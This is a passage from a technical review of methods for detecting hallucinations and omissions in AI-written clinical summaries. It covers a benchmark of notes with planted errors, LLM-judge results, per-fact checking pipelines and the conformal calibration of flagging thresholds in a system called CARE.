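Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, which relate the parts of a text to one another through a calculation called attention. For each token $i$, the model computes a query vector $q_i$ and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ for every token $j$ it can see. The result is a set of weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

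Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors, and a higher weight $a_{ij}$ means that token $j$ contributes more. A query can pick out a line in the copy by its keys. Fu and colleagues suspect that models have trouble detecting omissions because a deleted line has no keys in the copy for a query to match.

Putting a marker wherever a line had been deleted, either the words "missing line" or a row of underscores, raised F1 by about 16 percentage points (a relative gain of 35.7%), averaged over three models and both markers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1, for example, rose from 66.9% to 83.3% with the "missing line" marker.

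The gain fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. A marker also shows how many lines are missing and where, so the model mostly has to look up the neighbouring lines in the original. We would expect the same gain if finding the gap were the hard part for some other reason, and the experiment didn't measure attention weights. Claude 4 Sonnet's poetry score also counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, since that model is presumably a transformer too.

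The original document contains every deleted line, including its keys, so a model can look for each of the original's lines in the copy if it has the room and the instructions to do so. Markers don't help someone check a real summary, because placing them would require knowing what was missing.

### Building notes with one known error

A clinical note rewords and rearranges a conversation, so matching lines between the two isn't enough to find omissions. Fox and colleagues built a benchmark for this task from medical consultations. Each flawed note in it has one planted error and is paired with a "clean twin" that doesn't have the error.

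They couldn't use clinicians' own notes as the answer key, because the 98 they had audited contained too many errors. Notes in the British collection averaged 10.7 important discrepancies with the transcript, and those in the American collection averaged 7.1. In one case, a doctor's remark that "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise) became a definite diagnosis. If these notes had been treated as complete, a judge that correctly reported an omission would have been penalized for a false alarm.

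The researchers built the omission pairs from the transcripts instead:

1. A model lists the facts that a complete note should contain, using only the transcript and giving a supporting quotation for each. Other models check the list.
2. Models correct an existing note against the list, which produces the clean twin.
3. A model maps every place where the clean note states each fact.
4. The researchers' software removes one fact, either everywhere or in all but one place.
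5. Models from different families check that the removal worked and that the note still reads naturally.

The researchers tested the first step on consultations for which people had already written down the facts. It recovered 646 of the 650 facts.

Removing a fact completely was surprisingly hard. Of 126 attempts, 44% failed the final check, mostly because the fact was still in the note or the text no longer read naturally. Clinical notes are repetitive, and 32% of the facts in the clean notes appeared more than once.

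The finished set has 500 pairs, of which 495 went into the main evaluation. In 150 of these the fact is gone completely, in 86 a fragment of it remains, and in 57 the note still states it in full somewhere else. The other 202 are controls from an earlier version of the benchmark, with added or altered content. The evaluation also has 112 clean twins, fewer than the number of flawed notes because several flawed notes can share one.

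### Eight judges and two kinds of error

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an LLM judge, one for each combination of three choices: whether it checked only for unsupported content or also for missing content, whether it gave a yes/no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it ran once or eight times with the results combined.

The main measure is how often a judge rates the flawed note below its clean twin, with ties counting as half:

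$$\text{paired discrimination} = P(\text{flawed} < \text{clean}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$$

Guessing gives a score of 0.5. The last two columns show how often each judge flagged a single note that had an omission and how often it flagged a clean one.

| Judge checks for | Answer | Times asked | Pairs: added or altered | Pairs: omissions | Omission notes flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
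| Unsupported content | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Unsupported content | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Unsupported content | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Unsupported content | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
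| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The first four were not asked to look for omissions, so their low scores there are unsurprising. The last four are stronger evidence that models miss omissions, because they were told to look for missing content and still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

Paired scores also overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, which never has a clean version of the same note to compare with. When given single notes, the judges either flagged very little or also flagged nearly a third of the clean notes.

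All eight designs used one GPT-family model with reasoning turned off and a low limit on answer length. The researchers reran two of them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose reasoning can't be turned off completely. The better of the two scored 0.961 on added or altered content and 0.683 on omissions. The stronger set-up raised both scores but left a wide gap between them.

### Does the gap appear elsewhere?

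In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a non-medical task. They asked LLMs to review lists of acceptable answers, such as all the words with a given meaning, after planting two wrong entries or removing two right ones. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86.0% of the wrong entries but only 14.8% of the missing ones. The larger Qwen2.5-72B found 37.5% of the missing entries, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions per complete list.

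Chen and colleagues argue that finding entries missing from a list is a different kind of task from checking the entries already on it. A reviewer can check a listed entry by asking whether it belongs, but has to think of a missing entry before checking it, so even a reviewer who judged every entry perfectly could overlook one that never came to mind.

A source document contains the candidates, but having them in view was evidently not enough to remove that difficulty in a similar test by Chen and colleagues. They showed GPT-5.1 all 15 candidate words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". It recovered 63.6% of the missing entries, but proposed additions for 54.4% of the lists that had nothing missing. That nine-point difference could be chance, while the difference for wrong entries was 30 points.

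In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, judges did little better than chance at identifying incomplete medical chatbot answers. The best, GPT-5 Mini, had an AUROC of 0.66. Adding worked examples to its prompt raised the share of incomplete answers it caught from 68% to 84%, but its AUROC fell to 0.62, so it was mainly flagging more answers. With any of the judges, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

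The judges' reasons were often wrong too. When a judge and the clinicians both considered an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about dropping a weight on the abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. This is weaker evidence about summaries, because the judges had no source and had to know what a good answer would contain. The "clinician" labels in the larger of the two datasets are also partly GPT-4.1's, because it applied the clinicians' criteria.

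*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, seems to be an exception. Fox and colleagues report that its results were better for omissions than for hallucinations. They attribute this to the task and to the study's use of F1, which depends on how common each error is. But the classifiers that Hussain and colleagues trained themselves did worse on omissions, as is usual, with F1 scores of 0.59 to 0.64, compared with 0.72 and 0.85 for hallucinations.

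People may not share the gap, since physicians in one study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as wrong statements.

### Remedies that didn't solve it

The table of eight judges includes three attempted remedies: asking about missing content, using a score, and asking eight times. Together they raised paired discrimination from 0.500 to 0.634, but none of the eight judges could usefully flag individual notes.

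Fox and colleagues also tried rewording the prompt of a judge that their company uses in its product. The original prompt included the line "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line slightly lowered the share of omissions the judge flagged, from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised the share to 25.6%, but the judge still missed about three quarters of the omissions. All three versions flagged 12.1% of clean notes.

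They then used GEPA, a prompt optimiser, to write the prompt. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, has a model review the errors, rewrites the prompt and keeps versions that score better. In the most careful of three attempts, one new prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. Another gained 0.4 points on the new consultations, far less than the normal variation between runs.

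One prompt from an earlier attempt told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. It did no better than the other prompts, because listing facts takes many words and the judge ran without reasoning and with a limit of 1,024 tokens. When the researchers later reran the prompt with room to reason, it became one of the two methods that partly worked.

### Turning "what is missing?" into presence checks

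Both methods replace the open question of whether the clinic note leaves anything out with a series of smaller ones, such as whether it records the penicillin allergy or the absence of fever. Each question gives the checker a specific item to look for. The methods reverse the support check in the way an earlier section described, but here the results are used to decide whether to flag a whole note.

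To find out which part of the change matters, Fox and colleagues compared several set-ups on 131 omissions that they had kept out of the prompt searches:

| What the judge did | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| Gave one score for the whole note | 0.570 |
| The same, with a list of the transcript's facts in the prompt | 0.634 |
| Gave one score, with reasoning turned up | 0.670 |
| Gave one score, with both the list and reasoning | 0.699 |
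| Gave a separate present-or-absent verdict on each fact, without reasoning | 0.786 |

The list accounts for roughly a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. The one-third figure is rough because it comes from a single run with the list, and runs without the list varied from 0.508 to 0.603. Still, the pattern matches GPT-5.1's trouble with the 15 words, where the model was also shown every candidate but didn't have to give a verdict on each one.

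Reasoning can partly substitute for making a model check items one by one. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was much worse at listing every word that fits a simple rule than at judging the words one by one, and that turning on reasoning almost closed this gap. Apparently, a model with enough room to reason can do the item-by-item check without being forced to.

#### The per-fact pipeline

The first method uses separate model calls:

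1. Extract the facts from the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Drop unsupported or duplicate facts, and grade the rest for severity on the written scale described in the previous section.
3. Decide whether the note conveys each fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. Take a second look at any fact that seems absent.
5. Flag the note if a critical fact is absent.

The last step, combining the verdicts on individual facts into a decision about the note, makes a large difference. Each note had about 38 facts, so one missing fact hardly changes a note's average coverage. Clean notes covered 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. Setting a threshold on a note's average coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions with 2.1% false alarms. Using the same verdicts, flagging a note when any critical fact was absent caught 20.6% with the same rate of false alarms.

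On the full evaluation set, the pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and 2.7% of the clean notes. It caught 39.7% of the critical omissions. Extending the rule to the next severity grade raised overall detection to 59.0%, but the pipeline then flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, because good notes often leave out facts of that grade.

The pipeline is much worse at finding hallucinations. Its coverage score had a paired discrimination of only 0.661 on added or altered content, because inventing a symptom doesn't remove any facts from the list. The pipeline therefore also needs a support check.

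#### The single call

The second method uses the optimiser's prompt with a higher reasoning setting. The model lists the facts and checks them within one response, then scores the note from 0 to 10. The researchers ran the prompt three times per note and flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two runs. This caught 36.9% of the omissions and 58.9% of the critical ones, with 6.2% false alarms. Individual runs caught 38.6% to 41.0% of the omissions, with 6.2% to 9.8% false alarms.

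The listed cost is about $0.05 per note for the single call and $0.45 for the pipeline. If a hospital checks several notes from one consultation, the pipeline can reuse its fact list. In the benchmark, this reuse lowered its cost to $0.14.

### What 1,000 notes would look like

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 notes and 200 of them have an omission like those in the benchmark. The pipeline would correctly flag about 49 of those 200 (200 × 24.6%) and wrongly flag about 22 of the other 800 (800 × 2.7%).

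| Method | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Notes with a missed omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-fact pipeline | 49 | 22 | 69% | 151 |
| Single call | 74 | 50 | 60% | 126 |

The single call finds 25 more flawed notes than the pipeline but also raises 28 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how long each flag takes to check. The pipeline identifies the missing fact and quotes the transcript, so a doctor can check the flag quickly. The single call gives only a score, so the doctor has to reread the note against the transcript. Both methods miss most of the 200 omissions.

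The false-alarm counts are uncertain because there were only 112 clean notes. The 95% intervals run from 7 to 61 false alarms for the pipeline and from 25 to 98 for the single call.

A result in the paper's appendix makes the advantage of both methods look smaller. Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the ordinary prompt that asks for one score, caught 44.9% of the omissions with a 9.6% false alarm rate when any score below 10 counted as a flag. That would be about 90 correct flags and 77 false alarms per 1,000 notes. The researchers chose this threshold after seeing the scores, but they did the same for the single call. They did not test whether the ordinary prompt would work as well as the optimiser's prompt on the GPT-family model if it had the same room to reason. The two scored nearly the same on the paired measure, at 0.670 and 0.669.

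### The same methods on real AI notes

The benchmark favours the pipeline because its clean notes are complete against a fact list made in much the same way as the pipeline's own, so the pipeline should find few gaps in them. Fox and colleagues answer this objection partly with a simpler checker that used different prompts and a different model to extract facts. It ranked the pairs about as well, although its own flagging rule was useless because it flagged 98.7% of clean notes. A physician who was also an author then reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which method, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

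A test on notes from the three commercial scribes in their census is more informative. It used 87 notes with a verified omission and 174 in which the census had found nothing wrong. The last column applies the rates to the same hypothetical 1,000 notes:

| Method | Omission notes flagged | Other notes flagged | Correct flags and false alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, original rule | 51.7% | 22.4% | 103 and 179 |
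| Single call, original rule | 85.1% | 44.2% | 170 and 354 |
| Single call, stricter threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% | 64 and 42 |
| Best of the eight judges, original rule | 29.9% | 9.8% | 60 and 78 |

With the original rules, false alarms outnumber correct flags for both methods. Some of these false alarms are probably real omissions, because the census applied a strict standard and a more lenient review found something to correct in nearly every note. The pipeline's correct flags usually seem to identify the right omission. An automatic comparison of the wording matched 34 of the 45 to the omission that the census had verified.

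The single call still beats the ordinary judge after the researchers reset its threshold, mainly because it raises fewer false alarms. But they reset the threshold on these same notes, and its lead in detection is small. A hospital should expect to set its own threshold on its own notes, and shouldn't rely on the 2.7% or 6.2% figures.

### When the fact is still somewhere in the note

Both methods fail when a fact is missing from the section where it belongs but appears elsewhere in the note. Suppose the "Allergies" section of the clinic note is blank, but the plan includes "avoid penicillin (allergic)". The pipeline checks whether the note records the allergy, finds it in the plan and marks it present. This is correct, but the pipeline misses the omission because it doesn't check which section the allergy is in.

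The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single call flagged four (7.0%), which is about its false-alarm rate. It flagged 53.3% of the notes that left the fact out completely.

It is debatable whether these are omissions. The information is still in the note. In 37 of the 61 such pairs in the whole benchmark, it is in the assessment or plan, where a doctor reading the whole note would probably see it. But in 55 of the 61, it is under a different heading from the text the researchers removed. A pharmacist who looks only at the allergy section would miss it.

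Changing the model may help with part of the problem. When Gemini 3.1 Pro did the checks, the pipeline's average coverage score distinguished these notes from their clean versions somewhat better than chance (0.636), but the flagging rule still caught none of the 33 tested. This may be because Gemini gave more "partly" verdicts, while the rule responds only to facts that are completely absent.

Fox and colleagues propose checking coverage section by section, but haven't tested it. The checker would look for the penicillin allergy in the allergy section, and the mention in the plan would no longer count. Someone would have to decide which facts belong under each heading. This is easy for allergies and current medicines, but much harder for a symptom that could reasonably go in the history or the assessment.

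## How can the rate of missed errors be controlled?

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off for flagging an error. A cut-off that works on one set of notes can fail on another. For example, the per-fact pipeline in the previous section raised far more false alarms on commercial scribes' notes than on its benchmark. The rate of missed errors can also shift, and this is harder to notice because nobody sees the errors a detector misses.

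Bedi and colleagues tested whether some common cut-offs kept the share of summaries with at least one unflagged hallucination within a 15% limit. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, three detectors exceeded the limit in five of seven tests. In one of the two tests that met it, an entailment model flagged 58% of the sentences in summaries of radiology reports. Cut-offs chosen for the best F1 on labelled examples exceeded the limit for hallucinations, or a similar one for omissions, in 22 of 30 settings.

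With CARE, the system that Bedi and colleagues built, the user chooses a tolerable rate of missed errors. The software then uses labelled documents to find a cut-off that meets it, a step called calibration.

### One threshold for hallucinations

CARE's judge, GPT-5-mini, grades each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). The average of the five grades is the sentence's support score. CARE flags every sentence with a score at or below a threshold $\lambda$.

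To choose $\lambda$, a hospital needs $n$ documents with summaries in which someone has labelled the hallucinations. A document fails at a given threshold if any hallucination in its summary would go unflagged. The clinic note would therefore fail if the wrong dose and the nausea were flagged but "ECG done" was not.

If $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of documents that fail and $\alpha$ is the target, conformal risk control picks the smallest $\lambda$, and so the fewest flags, that satisfies:

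$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The left side is the number of failures plus one, divided by $n + 1$. With 99 documents and a target of 15%, the number of failures plus one can be at most 15, so at most 14 documents may fail. Here is the choice with invented counts:

| Threshold $\lambda$ | Failures among 99 documents | (Failures + 1) / 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
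| 0.4 | 27 | 28% | Too many misses |
| 0.5 | 19 | 20% | Too many misses |
| 0.6 | 14 | 15% | Chosen |
| 0.7 | 8 | 9% | Meets the target with more flags than necessary |

The extra 1 stands for the next document. If we had labels for it and the other 99, we could choose the smallest threshold at which no more than 15 of the 100 fail. The new document comes from the same population, so it is equally likely to be any of the 100, and its chance of being one of the failures is at most 15%. Since its label is unknown, the rule counts it as a failure. This can only raise the threshold, and a higher threshold can only add flags, so the chance of a miss stays at or below 15%.

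This argument holds even if the judge is inaccurate, as long as raising the threshold never increases the loss. Angelopoulos (2026) points out in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the rule can fail arbitrarily badly without that property. One loss that lacks it is the error rate among only the answers a system is confident enough to give, which can go up or down as the threshold rises.

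The 15% is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, so an unlucky set of 99 documents can produce a threshold that misses more than 15%.

### Two gates for omissions

CARE surfaces a source sentence, meaning that it marks the sentence for review, only if the sentence passes two gates. Its importance score must be at least $\tau$, and its non-coverage score (1 minus the coverage score) must be at least $\gamma$. The loss for a document is the share of its omissions that CARE fails to surface:

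$$L(\tau, \gamma) = \frac{\text{omissions not surfaced}}{\text{all omissions in the document}}$$

A document without omissions has a loss of 0. The clinic note has four omissions (the dose, the allergy, the absence of fever and the ECG booking), so surfacing three of them gives a loss of 0.25. Bedi and colleagues use a fraction because missing one omission out of 20 in a long record shouldn't count as a complete failure.

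The rule for a single threshold doesn't work here, because there is no single "smallest" pair of thresholds. Hundreds of pairs might meet the target on the calibration documents, and picking the one with the least work would favour pairs that did well by luck. CARE instead uses fixed-sequence testing, a procedure from *Learn then Test* (2021):

1. Before looking at any results, list 441 pairs of thresholds in order of $\tau + \gamma$. The first pair, (0, 0), surfaces the whole source.
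2. Take the pairs in order and test the hypothesis that the pair's true average loss is above 15%. The test gives a p-value, which limits how likely such good calibration results would be if the hypothesis were true.
3. Continue as long as the p-value is at most 5%, and stop for good at the first pair that fails.
4. Among the pairs that passed, use the one that surfaces the fewest sentences.

A pair whose true average loss exceeds 15% can pass only if the first such pair on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. So with 95% confidence, every pair that passed has a true average loss of 15% or less, and the hospital can safely choose the one that requires the least work.

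Testing many thresholds without a fixed order usually weakens the guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims made by models that interpret images, tests each threshold at a target of 10% but can guarantee only 17% for all of them together.

Any order gives a valid guarantee if it is fixed in advance, but the order affects the workload. Bedi and colleagues tried learning a better order from a third of the calibration documents. This slightly reduced the number of surfaced sentences for radiology reports and discharge records, but raised it from 15 to 31 for doctor–patient conversations because fewer documents were left for the tests.

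### Why 19 documents are the minimum

The best possible calibration result is that CARE misses no omissions in any document. If the true average loss were above 15%, the chance of seeing no loss in $n$ documents would be less than $0.85^n$. That number has to be 0.05 or lower for a pair to pass:

$$0.85^{18} \approx 0.054 \qquad\qquad 0.85^{19} \approx 0.046$$

CARE therefore needs at least 19 documents, even if all of them are perfect. With fewer, it surfaces the entire source, which misses nothing but saves no work. By the same calculation, a 5% target would need at least 59 documents. The hallucination rule needs only six for a 15% target, because its guarantee holds only on average, without a 95% confidence requirement.

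Using more calibration documents also reduces the number of sentences to review. In conversations of about 51 sentences, CARE surfaced an average of 34 sentences for review with 25 calibration documents, 22 with 50 and 17 with 75. Calibrating on 100 documents cost between $0.58 for short radiology reports and $114 for long discharge records, with LLMs doing the summarizing, labelling and scoring.

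### Results on five kinds of document

Bedi and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B write the summaries and GPT-5 label the errors. They calibrated on a random 70% of the documents and tested on the rest, repeating this 100 times with a target of 15% for both kinds of error:

| Source | Summary sentences flagged | Hallucinations caught | Source sentences surfaced | Omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
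| Doctor–patient conversations | 13.7% | 87.5% | 29.3% | 88.7% |
| Notes from hospital stays | 13.5% | 85.7% | 62.0% | 89.5% |
| Radiology reports | 24.4% | 82.9% | 26.4% | 90.4% |
| Multi-note discharge records | 22.6% | 94.9% | 65.7% | 90.9% |
| Biomedical articles | 7.7% | 86.2% | 72.2% | 92.1% |

On average, 5.7% to 12.8% of summaries had an unflagged hallucination, and CARE missed 2.0% to 10.4% of a document's omissions. The omission figures are further below the target because the procedure has to leave a margin to meet a 95% confidence requirement.

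Reviewing possible omissions takes far more work than reviewing hallucination flags, which cover only one to eight sentences per summary. For omissions, CARE flagged about 15 sentences per conversation, 71 for a hospital stay and 236 for a set of discharge records. About 19% of the sentences flagged in the discharge records repeated others on the list, because clinicians copy text from one note to the next. Merging the repeats would still leave nearly 200 sentences to review.

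A rough comparison suggests that the importance scores saved reviewers little work on hospital stays. In the 16 hospital-stay documents that clinicians also labelled, GPT-5 judged about 84 sentences per document uncovered. A reviewer who read all of those would see every omission, while the 71 sentences CARE surfaced contained 89.5% of them. The scores saved more work on conversations, where about 30 sentences were uncovered and CARE surfaced 15.

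In one test conversation, a man with heart failure had a follow-up after an emergency visit. CARE flagged 6 of the 33 summary sentences for review, including both hallucinations, one of which was an instruction to monitor his blood pressure. It also flagged 6 of the 38 conversation turns, including the two with information the summary had omitted. In one of these, the doctor confirmed that he had no vision problems after cataract surgery. The other eight flags were false alarms.

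The guarantee gives reviewers more sentences to check. A simpler method skips the sequence of tests and chooses the pair that surfaces the fewest sentences while meeting the target on the calibration documents. Its lists were about 8% shorter than CARE's for long documents, and for radiology reports CARE surfaced 2.5 times as many sentences. But the simpler method has no guarantee, and its average loss on conversations was 15.0%, right at the limit.

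### Adding a second gate after calibration

Calibrating the importance threshold alone is valid if no later step filters out sentences that the summary seems to cover. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to choose sentences for summaries. Using importance alone to detect omissions, though, also surfaces important sentences that the summary already covers. For conversations, it surfaced 57.3% of the source, compared with 29.3% for CARE.

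Bedi and colleagues added an uncalibrated coverage gate, which shortened the list but broke the guarantee. Missed omissions rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, above the target on all five datasets. The coverage gate can drop a sentence that the calibration had counted as surfaced. For example, the importance gate might let the penicillin allergy through, but the judge might then wrongly decide that the note partly covers it. The same problem would arise if a designer later showed only the ten highest-scoring sentences.

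A simpler valid method multiplies the importance and non-coverage scores and calibrates one threshold on the product. It surfaced 30.5% of the source for conversations and 63.3% for hospital stays, only slightly more than CARE. For radiology reports, it surfaced 19.1%, less than CARE's 26.4%. Given these results, a hospital could reasonably start with this simpler method.

### The scorer determines the workload

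Bedi and colleagues also calibrated other models in place of GPT-5-mini. Each cell gives the share of summary sentences flagged for hallucinations, then the share of source sentences surfaced for omissions:

| Scorer | Conversations | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.7% / 29.3% | 13.5% / 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% / 35.4% | 14.5% / 63.8% |
| Entailment model (DeBERTa) | 48.3% / 56.6% | 61.2% / 75.8% |
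| AlignScore | 66.3% / 56.8% | 58.7% / 72.7% |
| Similarity of BERT vectors | 86.0% / 64.8% | 84.8% / 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% / 83.5% | 100% / 74.0% |

All of the miss rates were below the 15% target or within one percentage point of it. Qwen3.5-4B met the target for hallucinations by flagging every sentence, which shows that a detector can have a valid guarantee and still be useless.

In the table, only the Qwen row describes an omission checker that could run entirely on local hardware, which matters for hospitals that can't send records to an outside company. The entailment model, AlignScore and BERT replaced GPT-5-mini only for support and coverage, and GPT-5-mini still scored importance.

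GPT-5-mini's lead may also be partly an artefact, because GPT-5 produced the labels and the two models may share biases. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage for LLMs. On biographies and answers written from reference texts, small entailment models matched or beat open LLMs as scorers, using less than a hundredth of the computation. The best entailment model had been trained on whole documents, which may explain part of the difference. The safest course is to calibrate several scorers on local documents and keep the one that raises the fewest flags.

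### What a 15% target doesn't promise

CARE's 15% target is for the share of all summaries with a missed hallucination, including summaries with nothing to catch, so meeting it doesn't mean catching 85% of hallucinations. Radiology report summaries had only about one hallucination for every three summaries, so a detector could miss many of them and stay near the limit. AlignScore left a hallucination unflagged in 15.0% of these summaries and caught only 52.9% of the hallucinations. A hospital should therefore also ask what share of errors a detector catches.

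The guarantee also holds only on average across documents, not for each one. For hospital stays, CARE missed 10.4% of omissions in the average document, but at least a third of them in one document out of 20. In each of the three kinds of long document, between 56% and 94% of documents had at least one omission that CARE missed. The loss also gives every omission in a document the same weight, so a missed drug allergy counts no more than any other missed omission. Bedi and colleagues say the method could weight omissions by severity, but they had no clinically validated weights.

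An average can hide poor performance for one group of patients. Suppose CARE missed every omission in the 10% of visits that used an interpreter and 5% of omissions in all other visits. The average miss rate would be 14.5%, which meets the target.

#### When the documents or the model change

The argument for the guarantee fails if new documents differ from the calibration documents. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated on short discharge records and tested on long ones, 17.5% of summaries had an unflagged hallucination. Omission thresholds held up better, and 19 of 20 transfers from one dataset to another stayed within the target. This result is less reassuring because the thresholds had a wide margin and CARE was already surfacing most of the text in three of the datasets.

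Other studies found larger failures. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, moved thresholds between datasets for tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers, all of them to datasets where the model's own error rate was above the target. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) found that models were underconfident on drug labels and overconfident on radiology reports. A threshold suited to the drug labels would therefore accept too many errors in the radiology reports.

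The share of sentences flagged also depends on which model writes the summaries. After recalibration for conversations, CARE had to flag 37.8% of the sentences in Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries and 62.0% in GPT-5's, compared with 13.7% in Llama's. A hospital whose scribe vendor switches models would need new labels and might face a very different workload.

#### When the labels are wrong

CARE controls the rate of missed errors only for errors that GPT-5 labelled, which aren't always the ones a clinician would find. Bedi and colleagues checked its thresholds against two clinicians' labels on 46 documents. CARE flagged 73 (88%) of the 83 hallucinated sentences in the two sets of labels combined. For omissions in 15 conversations, the average loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. The sample is small, but it suggests that whether CARE meets a target can depend on which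 clinician labels the errors.

The researchers then randomly removed 20% of the hallucination labels from the calibration data, which raised the share of summaries with an unflagged hallucination to at most 15.9%. The share rose more when the labels missed the same hallucinations as the judge, reaching 27.1% for discharge records.

This kind of overlap occurs in the conversations, where GPT-5 failed to label 19 hallucinations that clinicians had found, and GPT-5-mini gave 7 of those a perfect support score. Any threshold that catches those seven also flags every sentence. Calibrating on clinicians' labels would at least show how often this happens. Using 50 to 100 labelled documents brought the workload close to its final level.

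### Flagging, rejecting or deleting

A system can also control hallucinations through abstention, which means withholding any summary that looks unreliable. Bedi and colleagues calibrated two abstention rules to the same 15% target, one based on a summary's lowest support score and the other on its mean. Depending on the dataset, the rules rejected 28% to 84% of summaries. The lowest-score rule rejected up to 73% of the summaries that had no hallucinations. CARE instead kept every draft and flagged 8% to 24% of sentences.

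Better scoring would reduce the number of rejections, but only to a point. Kotte gives the minimum. If a share $\mu$ of outputs contain an error and at most a share $\alpha$ of the released ones may, the system must reject at least:

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

In the audit of emergency department summaries described earlier, 42% contained a hallucination. Even a perfect detector would have to reject (0.42 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 36%, of all summaries to lower the rate among released summaries to 10%.

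A third option is to delete doubtful claims automatically. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes a method by Mohri and Hashimoto that sets a threshold so that all the remaining claims are probably true. When Chen and colleagues tested this approach, strict targets often left answers empty or uninformative. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. Deletion is a particularly poor fit for clinical notes, because removing a true statement that got a low score creates an omission.

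Kuwahara and colleagues avoid hallucinations by building summaries from sentences copied from the source. With 100 calibration documents, their method guarantees that a chosen share of summaries will keep at least a chosen share of the important sentences. But the summaries can be long. For transcripts of company earnings calls, they aimed to keep 80% of the important sentences in 80% of summaries. Only 10% of the sentences were important, but the best scorer could remove just 37% of the text.

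Asking an LLM to keep the important content was less reliable. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini ten examples and told it what share of that content to retain, only 55% to 70% of its summaries retained that much. Having it rewrite the extracted sentences worked better, but the guarantee no longer applied to the rewritten text.

Flagging suits long drafts that someone will review anyway, since the reader can still use the rest of the summary when one sentence is doubtful. But a flagged hallucination is still in the text. CARE's guarantee covers whether the flag appears, and its developers' small clinician study offers only early evidence of how reviewers respond to flags. If nobody will check the flags before the summary is used, rejecting doubtful summaries is safer.

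## How are discrepancies shown to a user for correction?

Software can mark a hallucination where it appears in the output, but it has to mark an omission in the source or list it beside the output. To correct an omission, the reviewer must therefore look away from the output and decide where the missing fact should go.

### Colored flags and cards

CARE, a system by Bedi and colleagues, puts red flags on summary sentences that are probably unsupported and blue flags on source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary.

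A blue flag leaves the sentence in its context, which helps when the source is a conversation. In the heart-failure visit mentioned earlier, one flagged line reads "okay. so, no vision problems." That would mean little on a list, but in the transcript it directly follows a discussion of the patient's cataract operation.

A red flag covers a whole sentence, even if only part of it is wrong. One hallucination in the same summary was a sentence about a nurse coming in to review the patient's medications and explain how to take them, but the doctor had said only that the nurse would come in. A reviewer still has to find that line in the transcript and work out which part of the sentence is hallucinated.

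Lin and colleagues used cards when clinicians reviewed the possible omissions found by OmitEHR. Each card had:

- the source sentence and the type of note it came from
- an LLM's short explanation of the event, without a verdict
- the coverage checker's reason for considering the sentence missing
- buttons for the clinician's verdict

A clinician who rejected a card also recorded whether the content was unimportant or already in the summary. For 66 of the 179 rejected OmitEHR cards, a clinician recorded that the summary already covered the content. Also quoting the closest passage in the summary on the card would make this quicker to check.

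Cards are easier to sort by importance than flags scattered through a long record. But they leave out the surrounding text, and the explanation only partly replaces it. Lin and colleagues added the explanations because their reviewers had never treated the patients, so a doctor checking their own note might not need them. The reviewers judged the cards but didn't edit the summaries, so the study doesn't show how well cards work for making corrections.

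### Links to the evidence

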